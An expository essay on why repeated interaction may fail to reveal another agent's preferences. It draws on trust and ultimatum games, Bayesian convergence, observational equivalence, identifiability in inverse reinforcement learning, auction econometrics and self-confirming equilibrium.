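# Why repeated interaction may not reveal other agents' preferences

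## The argument that time reveals preferences, and where it can fail

Agents interact repeatedly when they deal with one another many times, as a supplier and a regular buyer do. Each can see what the other does but cannot directly observe the other's preferences, which govern how it will act when circumstances change. Game theorists study how to act without knowing others' preferences, while statisticians and philosophers of science study how evidence reduces that uncertainty.

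Repeated interaction can be expected to reveal another agent's preferences under six conditions, which people rarely state. Someone who misjudges a stranger on the first day should then judge better after a hundred days and make few mistakes after ten thousand. If one of the conditions fails, an agent can interact with another forever, reason correctly, and still be wrong about what the other wants.

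### Preferences, beliefs and types

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which agent A prefers X to Y whatever anyone else thinks of X and Y. An agent who compares all the outcomes of a game in this way has a ranking of them, and "its preference" can refer to the whole ranking. A utility function represents the ranking by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. The numbers need not measure pleasure. When outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between the numbers also matter, because the agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and compares the totals.

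Choices depend on beliefs about facts as well as on preferences. Picking one of two sweets may show little more than which one a person likes, but picking a university course also depends on what the student thinks the course will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as an important objection to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and leave out mental states. Even under his definition, much of the problem of learning preferences would remain, because the choices that define a preference would include those an agent would make in situations it never meets, and nobody observes those choices.

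In this section, the learner is the agent forming beliefs, and the partner is the agent whose preferences it is trying to learn. The learner's observations are what it sees, normally the partner's actions and the learner's own payoffs. Its preference space is the set of rankings it considers possible for the partner. Game theorists handle this kind of uncertainty with John Harsanyi's method of treating each player as one of several "types". According to Econlib's biography of Harsanyi, a type covers the player's possible preferences and the probabilities the player assigns to the other players' types.

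### The trust game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the modern form of the trust game as an experiment with anonymous participants that excluded reputation, contracts and threats of punishment. In a simple version, the learner moves first and decides whether to trust. If it does, the partner decides whether to reciprocate or exploit.

| Learner | Partner | Learner receives | Partner receives |
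|---|---|---|---|
| does not trust | has no move | 1 | 1 |
| trusts | reciprocates | 2 | 2 |
| trusts | exploits | 0 | 3 |

These are amounts of money, and partners differ in how they value them. Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, separates a player's material payoffs from its all-things-considered preferences, which may take account of what others receive. A partner that cares only about its own money exploits, since 3 is more than 2. If it instead values each unit of the learner's money at a fraction *a* of a unit of its own, reciprocating is worth 2 + 2*a* and exploiting is still worth 3, so it reciprocates whenever *a* is above one half. A dislike of being ahead can have the same effect. If the partner subtracts *b* for each unit of advantage over the learner, exploiting is worth 3 − 3*b*, and it reciprocates whenever *b* is above one third.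 Sugden mentions both motives as possible explanations of reciprocation, but doubts that either captures what it means to repay trust, because neither depends on what the first player has just done.

A learner that cares only about its expected money should trust when it puts the chance of reciprocation above one half, because trusting yields 2 if the partner reciprocates and nothing otherwise, while not trusting yields a certain 1. People do not follow this rule. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, report two studies with payoffs in the same proportions. Each player got $5 without trust and $10 if the partner honoured it; if the partner did not, the partner got $15 and the truster nothing. On average, the students put the chance that their partner would honour trust at 44% in one study and 49% in the other, yet 63% and 56% of them trusted. Dunning and colleagues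 attribute much of the excess to a social norm: people are reluctant to insult a stranger's character by withholding trust. An observer who assumed that the trusting students were confident of repayment would often have been wrong, so even in a game this small, a choice is an uncertain guide to the beliefs and preferences behind it.

### Actions, strategies and preferences

Suppose that a partner has reciprocated fifty times in a row. The learner can be right about this partner in more than one sense.

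A learner that has seen its partner reciprocate fifty times can be right about the partner's next action, its strategy, or the preferences that the strategy serves. The next action will probably be another reciprocation. The strategy is the complete plan of what the partner would do in every situation the game could produce, including situations that never come up. The learner can't tell from fifty reciprocations what the partner would do in a round it knew to be the last, or after the learner had withheld trust ten times. Even a learner that knew the whole strategy might not know the partner's preferences, since a partner that values the learner's income and a partner that dislikes being ahead can follow the same plan in this game and different plans in another.

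Learning preferences is worth the extra trouble because they carry over to new situations. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) models populations that play a sequential game whose possible outcomes grow in number over time. Naive players treat every new combination of outcomes as a fresh problem. Sophisticated players record which of two outcomes the others choose and use these records in games they have never seen. They have less to learn, because with 20 possible outcomes and a game that can end in four places, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 different games but only 190 pairs of outcomes to rank. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (2012), which uses a closely related model, finds that when new outcomes appear at a rate within a middle range, the probability that sophisticated players know their opponents' preferences approaches 1, while the probability that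 naive players have met the current game before approaches 0.

### The argument in six premises

The case for optimism about time can be set out as follows.

1. Different preferences lead to different observable behaviour. Otherwise the learner has nothing to notice, however long it watches. The two kinds of reciprocating partner above already put this premise under strain.
2. The learner's choices create the situations in which the difference shows. A partner whom nobody trusts never gets the chance to reciprocate or exploit.
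3. A learner in doubt will experiment, which means accepting some expected loss now for the sake of information. A patient learner has reason to do so, but the reason can run out before the doubt does.
4. The partner does not hide its preferences. A selfish partner that expects many more rounds may reciprocate for now, to keep the trust coming.
5. The true preference is in the learner's preference space, and the learner gives it a probability above zero. Updating moves probability around among the hypotheses with which the learner started, and cannot add one that it left out.
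6. The partner's behaviour does not shift because the learner is learning it. A partner that adapts to the learner's growing confidence makes the earlier observations out of date.

Therefore, given enough rounds, the learner's beliefs settle on the partner's true preference.

Theorists who study this kind of learning often have to build some of these premises into their models. Robalino and Robson state the fourth explicitly when they write that, for players to learn preferences from choices, the others "cannot be completely free to act contrary to their own preferences". They assume very large populations and random matching, so that no single player can gain by misleading anybody. Those assumptions don't hold when the same two agents meet repeatedly, and one may then gain by misleading the other.

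### How beliefs converge when all six premises hold

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief after an observation. The learner works out how probable the observation was under each hypothesis, and moves towards the hypothesis that made it more probable. With two hypotheses, A and B, the rule is one multiplication:

new odds on A = old odds on A × (probability of the observation if A is true ÷ probability of the observation if B is true)

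The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the learner's preference space contains only two rankings. A fair-minded partner prefers that both get 2, and a selfish partner prefers to take 3 and leave the learner nothing. Mood and error make each act against its ranking in some rounds. As a result, a fair-minded partner reciprocates 80% of the time and a selfish one 40%. A selfish partner that errs this often is not very realistic, but it keeps the learning slow enough to follow. Each reciprocation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, which doubles the odds that the partner is fair-minded. Each exploitation has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3, which divides those odds by three.

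Suppose the learner starts with pessimistic odds of 1 to 4 that the partner is fair-minded, but the partner is fair-minded and reciprocates in exactly the expected proportion.

| Rounds of trust | Reciprocations | Exploitations | Odds that the partner is fair-minded | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 202 to 1 | 99.5% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 4.7 million to 1 | over 99.99% |

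Real sequences would fluctuate more, but the odds would still tend to move toward the truth. A typical round multiplies the odds that the partner is fair-minded by about 1.4 if it is fair-minded and by about 0.7 if it is selfish, so the learner could stay wrong only through a run of luck that becomes less likely as the rounds accumulate.

An observer's initial beliefs matter little once enough evidence has accumulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. That result is nearly 18,000 times more probable if the coin has a three-in-four tendency to heads than if it is fair. An observer who initially thought fairness 100 times more plausible than this bias should now think it less than a hundredth as plausible. The entry generalizes this with the Likelihood Ratio Convergence Theorem. If a true hypothesis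 and a rival assign different probabilities to what the observer might see, a long enough series of observations that could separate them will very probably drive the likelihood ratio of the rival to the true hypothesis towards zero.

The six premises meet this theorem's conditions. The two rankings must lead to different rates of reciprocation, the learner must keep trusting the partner so that it observes those rates, and the partner's true ranking must be one of the two. The rates of 80% and 40% must also stay constant, which they will not if the partner is pretending to have different preferences or responding to what the learner has learned.

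Willingness to experiment matters a good deal even here. At first, the learner puts the chance of reciprocation at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, so trusting has an expected payoff of 0.96, against a certain 1 for not trusting. A learner that considers only the current round therefore declines to trust. It then doesn't observe how the partner responds to trust, so its odds stay at 1 to 4 and it makes the same choice in the next round. If it had accepted the expected loss of 0.04 just once and the partner had reciprocated, its odds would have risen to 1 to 2, and trusting would then have had the higher expected payoff even in a single round.

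Another classical theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, concerns forecasts instead of hypotheses. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents it with two agents who have different initial beliefs and watch the same endless stream of data. If the first agent gives positive probability to everything that has positive probability for the second, then the second can be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will converge. If the second agent's beliefs are the true probabilities, the theorem implies that a learner whose initial beliefs exclude nothing that can really happen will come to forecast correctly. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later applied the idea to repeated games. But a learner can correctly forecast everything that will actually occur without knowing what the partner would have done in other situations, or why.

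### The assumption of a settled preference

All six premises rest on the assumption that the partner has a ranking and keeps it from the first round to the last. Habit and imitation can change what people want, and a learner would then be trying to learn preferences that keep changing. Some psychologists also question whether the ranking exists beforehand. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences while they are choosing or answering.

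His main evidence is the preference reversal. In a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, each with some chance of a loss. People chose the two about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time, and 87% of the people who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot above it. A learner who saw only these people's choices would infer the opposite ranking from one who saw only their prices.

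Economists who suspected a flaw in the experiments raised the stakes and tightened the controls, but the reversals persisted. Slovic reports that they disappeared only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This gives some support to the argument that repeated interaction reveals preferences, since the repetition may have helped people find out what they had wanted all along. But it may instead have trained them into a consistent ranking that they did not have before, in which case there was no true preference at the start for anyone to learn.

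## Different preferences that produce the same behaviour

The first premise, that different preferences lead to different observable behaviour, fails in the trust game. The partner that values the learner's income and the partner that dislikes being ahead both reciprocate every time, if their motives are strong enough and they make no mistakes. A learner could trust either of them ten thousand times and still be unable to tell which partner it has.

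### Observational equivalence and identifiability

If the partner's preference is R, then f(R) is the probability distribution over everything the learner can observe. The function f includes everything that determines how a preference leads to data, including the partner's beliefs, how it makes decisions, and the situations in which the learner meets it. Two preferences R and R′ are observationally equivalent if f(R) = f(R′).

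If f(R) = f(R′), every possible observation has the same probability under both preferences, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. A learner that starts with odds of 3 to 1 on R over R′ still has odds of 3 to 1 after a million rounds. No other statistical method can distinguish R from R′ either, because the data depend on the preference only through f(R).

A preference is identifiable from a certain kind of data if no other member of the preference space has the same f. It is partially identifiable if the data can only narrow it to a set of preferences. In the trust game, endless reciprocation rules out a purely selfish partner, but not one with a strong enough concern for the learner or dislike of being ahead. The learner may reasonably feel that it is still making progress in later rounds, but if the partner makes no errors, it could have learned everything from the first round.

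A learner can eventually tell apart two kinds of partner that reciprocate at slightly different rates, though it may learn slowly, but it can never do so if the rates are exactly equal. For example, if one kind reciprocates 80% of the time and the other 79%, a learner that starts with even odds would typically need about 15,000 rounds to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the correct kind.

### Beliefs, desires and ways of deciding

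Much of the ambiguity comes from the chooser's beliefs. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that choices reveal preferences only to someone who also knows the chooser's beliefs. For example, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, even though he would prefer a life with her to death.

Watching more choices does not always separate an agent's beliefs from its preferences. Suppose a farmer values a ticket that pays $10 if it rains as much as one that pays $20 if it stays dry. He may think rain is twice as likely as dry weather, or he may think the two are equally likely but have twice as much use for a dollar when it rains, because rain spoils his crop. A small bet is worth the probability of winning times the value of a dollar if he wins, and under both explanations that product is twice as large for rain as for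 dry weather. So he would accept and refuse the same small bets on the weather under either explanation.

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a partial solution in 1926. His method starts with an event that the agent considers as likely as not and does not care about for its own sake. The agent's choices between bets on this event show how much it values different prizes, and those values can then be used to measure its beliefs about other events. The method assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and values each prize the same whatever happens, and the farmer may not meet these assumptions.

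Philosophers of language met the same difficulty. Donald Davidson, in "Radical Interpretation" (1973), considered someone trying to understand an unfamiliar language. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what the speaker believes, so the interpreter needs to know one to work out the other. Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the world and works out the meanings from there. David Lewis, in a 1974 paper with the same title, added desires, asking how someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. His constraints include crediting Karl with beliefs and desires that make sense for a person with his history and give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis held that if two quite different interpretations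 ever met all the known constraints perfectly, this would only prove that some constraints were missing.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its preferences, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Even an observer that knows the agent's behaviour in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour. A partner that has reciprocated fifty times may be fair-minded and good at getting what it wants, but it may also be selfish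 and reliably choose the option it likes least, or want nothing and reciprocate by reflex.

Favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse partner or the reflexive one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Turning a partner that maximizes R into one that minimizes −R takes two changes of sign, so the perverse explanation is about as short as the sensible one. The reflexive explanation is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a real person is longer than these, and they support this by pointing to the many particular biases such an account would have to specify. Even if that conjecture is false, simplicity gives little reason to favour a preference over its exact opposite.

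People often agree in their judgements of what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and that these assumptions did not come from observation. Davidson's and Lewis's principles are such assumptions. A learner that assumes its partner is roughly rational can set aside the possibility that the partner is perverse, but it must start the interaction with that assumption.

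### A responder with two possible motives

Ambiguity can remain even when the learner knows that its partner is perfectly rational. Jesse Clifton gives an example based on the ultimatum game in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021). A proposer offers a responder a share *s* of a pot worth 1. If the responder accepts, they split the pot as proposed, and if it rejects, both get nothing. In experiments, people often reject low offers, even though accepting any positive offer would get them more money.

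In Clifton's model, the responder regards offers under 0.4 as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer lowers its utility by F, the strength of its dislike of unfair treatment. Rejecting one raises its utility by I, the amount it expects to gain later from a reputation for toughness.

- Utility of accepting an unfair offer: *s* − F
- Utility of rejecting an unfair offer: I

The responder accepts if *s* − F is greater than I, or equivalently if *s* is greater than F + I, so only the sum affects its behaviour. Suppose the proposer considers two possibilities, a fairness model with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05, and a reputation model with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. The sum is 0.2 in both, so the responder rejects offers below 0.2 and accepts offers above it under either model. Watching more of these games therefore never changes the probabilities the proposer assigns to the two models. This is also a simple case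 of the belief and desire problem, since F is a preference and I depends on what the responder believes about the future.

If both players know that this is their last game and that nobody will hear of the result, a reputation is worthless. The term I then drops out, and the responder accepts any offer greater than F.

| Model | Responder accepts offers above, in ordinary play | Responder accepts offers above, in a known single game |
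|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Reputation | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The proposer has two reasonable offers. If it offers slightly more than 0.15, the responder accepts under either model and the proposer keeps about 0.85. If it offers slightly more than 0.05, it keeps about 0.95 under the reputation model and gets nothing under the fairness model. If the proposer assigns probability *q* to the reputation model, its expected payoff from the low offer is about 0.95*q*, which exceeds 0.85 when *q* is above 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.895. A proposer that began with *q* at 0.5 therefore makes the higher offer. A proposer that began at 0.9 expects about 0.855 from the low offer, so it makes that one. If the responder's real motive is fairness, it refuses the low offer and both get nothing.

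Clifton acknowledges choosing a prior that gives a bad result. A proposer with *q* = 0.9 may still be reasoning well, since the low offer earns slightly more on average if nine in ten responders are protecting a reputation. But if 0.9 was a poor guess, ordinary play will never correct it, whereas a record of this responder refusing an offer of 0.1 in a game known to be one-off would. Clifton expects ambiguity to be worse between strategic agents than in other settings, because a model of the responder has to include the responder's own model of other players, which multiplies the candidate explanations, and because some agents will try to be hard to interpret.

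### Bids that fit two kinds of bidder

Economists who study auctions face a similar ambiguity. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidders may have private values, as when each knows what a painting is worth to it, regardless of what the others think. Or the object may have a common value. An oil field, for example, is worth much the same to any buyer, but each bidder can only estimate that worth. With common values, the winner is probably the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, so winning suggests that it overestimated the object's worth. Careful bidders allow for this by bidding less.

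Jean-Jacques Laffont and Quang Vuong showed in "Structural Analysis of Auction Data" (1996) that bids alone cannot separate common values from affiliated private values. Private values are affiliated, roughly speaking, when a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. Their argument starts from the condition that a bidder's best bid *b* satisfies in equilibrium:

value of winning when the strongest rival has the same estimate = *b* + G(*b*) ÷ g(*b*)

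Here G(*b*) is the probability that the highest rival bid is below *b*, and g(*b*) is the probability density of the highest rival bid at *b*, both for a bidder who has bid *b*. An economist can calculate the right-hand side from a large enough record of bids. With private values, the left-hand side is the object's worth to the bidder. With common values, it is an estimate of that worth that already allows for the bad news. So an economist can take the bids from a common-value auction, calculate the right-hand side for each, and call the results private values. Bidders with those private values would have bid exactly the same amounts.

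This can be checked with two bidders, each with an estimate *x* drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the rival bids half its own estimate, a bid of *b* wins with probability 2*b*. If the object is worth *x* to the bidder, the expected profit is 2*b*(*x* − *b*), which is greatest at *b* = *x*/2. If the object is instead worth the average of the two estimates to whoever wins, its value depends on the rival's estimate too. A bid of *b* wins only against estimates below 2*b*, which average *b*, so the object is worth (*x* + *b*)/2 to the winner on average. The expected profit is then *b*(*x* − *b*), which is also greatest at *b* = *x*/2.

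With a third bidder, bids in the two cases differ. Private-value bidders bid two thirds of their estimates, while bidders for an object worth the average of all three estimates bid only five ninths of theirs. Philip Haile, Han Hong and Matthew Shum later developed tests for common values that compare auctions with different numbers of bidders. An economist can't use such a test if the records all come from auctions with the same number of bidders and no reserve price high enough to affect bidding.

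### What behaviour leaves open about reward functions

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked out in some detail which preferences remain indistinguishable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume that an agent moves between states by taking actions, and receives a reward R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) when action *a* takes it from state *s* to state *s*′. The agent aims to maximise its total reward, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by the discount factor γ to the power *t*. They treat each source of data as a function f of R, as above, and ask which changes to R leave f(R) unchanged.

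One such change, potential shaping, assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′. Along any path, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, which leaves only the −Φ of the starting state. Every plan from that state changes in value by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same. An observer could believe that the agent strongly likes entering some room and equally dislikes leaving it, and never see evidence against this.

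An agent that maximizes its expected total reward also behaves the same if reward is moved between an action's chance outcomes without changing the action's average reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 for those outcomes produce the same behaviour as rewards of 10 and −8, because both pairs average 1.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What can still vary in the reward function |
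|---|---|
| The full behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The full behaviour of an agent that errs less often when errors cost more | Potential shaping, and redistribution between chance outcomes |
| Comparisons of complete histories, with errors of the same kind | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for moves that can never come up |
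| Comparisons of any fragments of histories, with errors of the same kind | Only the rewards for impossible moves |

A flawless agent reveals less about its preferences than one that makes mistakes. The flawless agent's choices show which action it prefers, but not how strongly. If an agent errs more often when little is at stake, the frequency of its errors also shows how strong its preferences are. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form, which real people's errors rarely have.

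Econometricians had studied the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields separately developed very similar models and share the identification problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces this problem to the fact that behaviour in these models depends only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so raising all the values equally does not change behaviour. Researchers commonly respond with a normalization, such as assuming that they know the reward for one action. This selects one of the equivalent reward functions but gives no reason to think it is the true one.

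Asking the partner to compare options directly can also leave their preferences ambiguous. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a person choosing one option over another as their level of attention multiplied by how much better they like that option, plus a default tendency towards one of the options. If someone picks A over B 80% of the time, the log-odds are about 1.39. Assuming full attention, they may like A better by 1.39 and have no default, or like B better by 1 and have a default of 2.39 towards A. The paper proves that if defaults are unrestricted, any set of values fits the answers, so more answers of this kind do not help identify the person's preferences.

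### Whether the remaining differences matter

Most of the ambiguities above hold only for the situations that the learner has seen, so they involve real differences in preference even if preferences are just patterns of choice. Some other ambiguities don't matter. For example, a utility function and the same function with every number doubled represent one preference, so the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. But the two reciprocating partners could behave identically for ten thousand rounds and still choose differently when first offered a choice between 2 for both players and a split that gives the learner 4 and the partner 1.5. The partner that values the learner's money at a fraction *a* of its own compares 2 + 2*a* with 1.5 + 4*a*, and picks the second, since *a* is above one half. The partner that merely dislikes being ahead is not ahead in either case, so it keeps its 2.

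The same is true of the chance outcomes. If the probability of the first outcome falls from one half to one tenth, the rewards of 1 and 1 still average 1, but those of 10 and −8 now average −6.2. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. When rewards can depend on which outcome occurs, a reward function can fit all of an agent's behaviour in one environment and still assign any average rewards in another environment to the actions whose outcome probabilities differ there.

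The same difficulty arises in forecasting the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. Past data could hardly show what Danes would do under a much lower tax, because the tax had varied so little. Economists used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then used those estimates to simulate the effects of lower taxes. Two sets of preferences that fit the existing data equally well could give different forecasts.

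Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse partner is a harder case, because an agent that always picks what it likes least can behave exactly like a sensible agent in every environment. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the agent, but it matters to someone who wants to help it, since giving it more of what it chooses would make it worse off.

In practice, a learner only has to act well, so it can tolerate ambiguity when the same action is best under every remaining candidate. Skalse and colleagues formalise this condition: if g(R) is what the learner needs to work out, the ambiguity is harmless when f(R) = f(R′) guarantees that g(R) = g(R′). They find that most kinds of data meet it if the learner only wants the best course of action in the environment where it collected the data. In Clifton's game, the condition holds as long as ordinary play continues, since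 the best offer is slightly more than 0.2 under both models. It fails in the single game, where the best offer is 0.15 under one model and 0.05 under the other. Even then, a proposer that knows both candidates can offer 0.15 and give up at most 0.10. This kind of caution is a fair substitute for knowing which model is right when a mistake in one direction is much worse than a mistake in the other.

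The condition can also fail without any change of environment. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) consider agents that discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *kt*. Psychologists think this describes people better than the usual multiplication by a constant factor per step. In their example, with *k* = 1, joining a gym gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and enjoying the results a step after that gives 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home, and an agent that foresees this never joins.

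An observer who watches such an agent walk past the gym might conclude that it doesn't value fitness enough to make the effort. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment with a guaranteed end, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour fits reward functions that imply different best behaviour for an agent with ordinary, consistent discounting. The exception is when the two kinds of discounting discount the first step into the future equally. An adviser could therefore watch hyperbolic discounters for ever without learning what would serve their long-term interests.

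### Measuring beliefs separately

A proposer in the ultimatum game who offers nearly half may want a fair division, or may want as much money as possible and fear a refusal. When choices reflect both beliefs and preferences, one remedy is to measure the beliefs separately, as Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) did for proposers in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*.

The experiment used a representative panel of the Dutch population, with 377 proposers and 335 responders dividing 1,000 points, worth €10. The possible offers were 0, 150, 300, 450, 550, 700, 850 and 1,000 points, deliberately excluding an equal split. After the proposers had chosen, the experimenters asked them how many people out of 100 would accept each offer. A further 260 proposers played the dictator game, in which the other player must accept any offer. These proposers had no reason to fear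 refusal, so their offers show how much they care about the other player's share.

Bellemare and colleagues then estimated proposers' preferences from the ultimatum game twice, once with the beliefs proposers had stated and once on the common assumption that proposers knew the true acceptance rates. They used each set of estimates to predict what people would do in the dictator game.

| | Share of dictator-game proposers giving nothing |
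|---|---|
| Actual | 7.3% |
| Predicted with stated beliefs | 6.9% |
| Predicted on the assumption of correct beliefs | 67.1% |

Expected payoffs in the ultimatum game help to explain the large error. Responders accepted an offer of 300 about 32% of the time and an offer of 450 about 93% of the time. If proposers had known this, a near-even offer would be no evidence of fairness, because a purely selfish proposer would expect about 220 points from offering 300 and 510 from offering 450. But proposers did not know these rates. In the model, a baseline proposer expects acceptance rates of about 42% and 54%, which makes the two offers worth roughly the same, at 290 and 300 points. Yet 92% of proposers offered 450 or 550, and only 4% offered 300. Given their beliefs, most proposers must have cared about the division itself.

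Bellemare and colleagues' estimates also showed different motives behind the same offers. In their simulations of men without jobs, the young and highly educated made near-even offers mainly because they expected responders to refuse lower ones, while the older and less educated made them because they disliked inequality. The groups would have been hard to tell apart from their ultimatum offers alone, but in the dictator game the young and educated were more selfish.

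A similar remedy works for comparison data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models in which a person's valuation of each answer from an AI system has an average and a spread. Comparisons between answers can't determine either, because doubling every average and every spread gives the same comparisons. Also asking whether a single answer meets each of two fixed standards, one higher than the other, determines its average and spread, because this gives two equations for the two unknowns.

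However, asking people what they believe introduces new errors. The Dutch proposers gave lower chances of acceptance when asked about acceptance than when asked about rejection, and the gap was widest for offers far from an even split. To correct for this, Bellemare and colleagues had to assume that the two wordings biased the answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, which they could not confirm from the stated beliefs alone. They also could not separate a dislike of inequality from a reluctance to see money go to waste. Their proposers answered anonymously after making their choices and had nothing to gain from a false answer, whereas a partner in a long relationship may have a good deal to gain from one.

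## Wrong beliefs that the learner's own choices never test

The second premise is that the learner's choices create the situations that reveal differences in preference. This can fail even when the preferences are fully identifiable and the learner reasons correctly from what it sees.

### A pessimist in the trust game

Suppose the learner meets a randomly chosen partner in every round and never meets the same one twice. Neither side has a reason to build a reputation, and the learner only needs to know what share of partners would reciprocate. It believes that 40% would. Trusting has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and not trusting gives 1, so the learner never trusts and never gets evidence about whether the 40% is correct.

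If the true share is 80%, trusting would yield 1.6 on average. The learner's error therefore lowers its average payoff by 0.6 a round, or about 6,000 over ten thousand rounds, even though every outcome it sees matches its expectations. Its partners also lose, since each would have received at least 2 instead of 1.

The learner would revise its estimate correctly if it saw anyone reciprocate, so its error does not come from confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe whatever suits one's existing opinion. Its belief is also not a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief brings about events that make it true, as when a rumour that a sound bank is failing leads depositors to empty it. The learner's distrust does not make its partners more selfish. In the ten-thousandth round 80% of them would still reciprocate, so the belief is as false as it was at the start.

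### Self-confirming equilibrium

Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named this kind of situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play takes. However often the players repeat the game, none of them sees anything that contradicts its beliefs, though those beliefs may be quite wrong about what would happen off that path.

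The definition in symbols, which Fudenberg and Levine (2009) set out in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, uses four terms. A strategy of player *i* is *s*ᵢ, and σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies that the other players really use. The belief μᵢ is what player *i* thinks those strategies are. Finally, X(*s*ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) is the set of decision points that play has some chance of reaching when player *i* uses *s*ᵢ. For every strategy *s*ᵢ in use there must be a belief μᵢ such that:

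- (a) *s*ᵢ gives player *i* the highest expected utility it can get, according to μᵢ
- (b) μᵢ is correct at every decision point in X(*s*ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, also imposes condition (a), but it requires beliefs to be correct at every decision point, including those that play never reaches. When the learner withholds trust, play reaches only the learner's own decision. The partner's decision is then outside X(*s*ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), so the learner can believe anything about it without violating condition (b).

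Self-confirming equilibrium and Nash equilibrium often predict the same observed behavior. Fudenberg and Levine note that in a two-player game whose chance events both players understand, if everyone in the same role holds the same belief, any self-confirming outcome is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. In the trust game, this is an equilibrium in which most partners plan to exploit. Even a fair-minded partner loses nothing by planning this, because nobody will trust it. An outside observer would see no trust in either this equilibrium or the example above. But the learner is right about the partners' plans in the Nash equilibrium, where those plans go against the partners' own preferences, and wrong in the example above, where the partners would have done what they like best.

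The outcomes can differ from those of a Nash equilibrium when learners in the same role hold different beliefs. Condition (b) allows this because each strategy in use can rest on its own belief. Some learners may think that 80% of partners reciprocate, so they trust and keep finding that 80% do. Others may think that 40% do, so they don't trust and never see whether their partners would have reciprocated. Both groups can continue indefinitely in what Fudenberg and Levine call a heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium. No Nash equilibrium has this outcome, because partners have to act on their real preferences when some learners trust, and a learner with correct beliefs about the partners would always trust.

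### What knowing the other player's payoffs rules out

Someone who knows what a partner wants can often work out what the partner would do in a situation that has never come up. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) added this reasoning to the theory in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In their simplest example, player 1 can end the game or pass the move to player 2, who then chooses between an option that is better for player 2 and one that is worse. Ordinary self-confirming equilibrium permits player 1 to end the game every time in the belief that player 2 would choose the worse option, but player 1 could not believe this if it knew player 2's payoffs.

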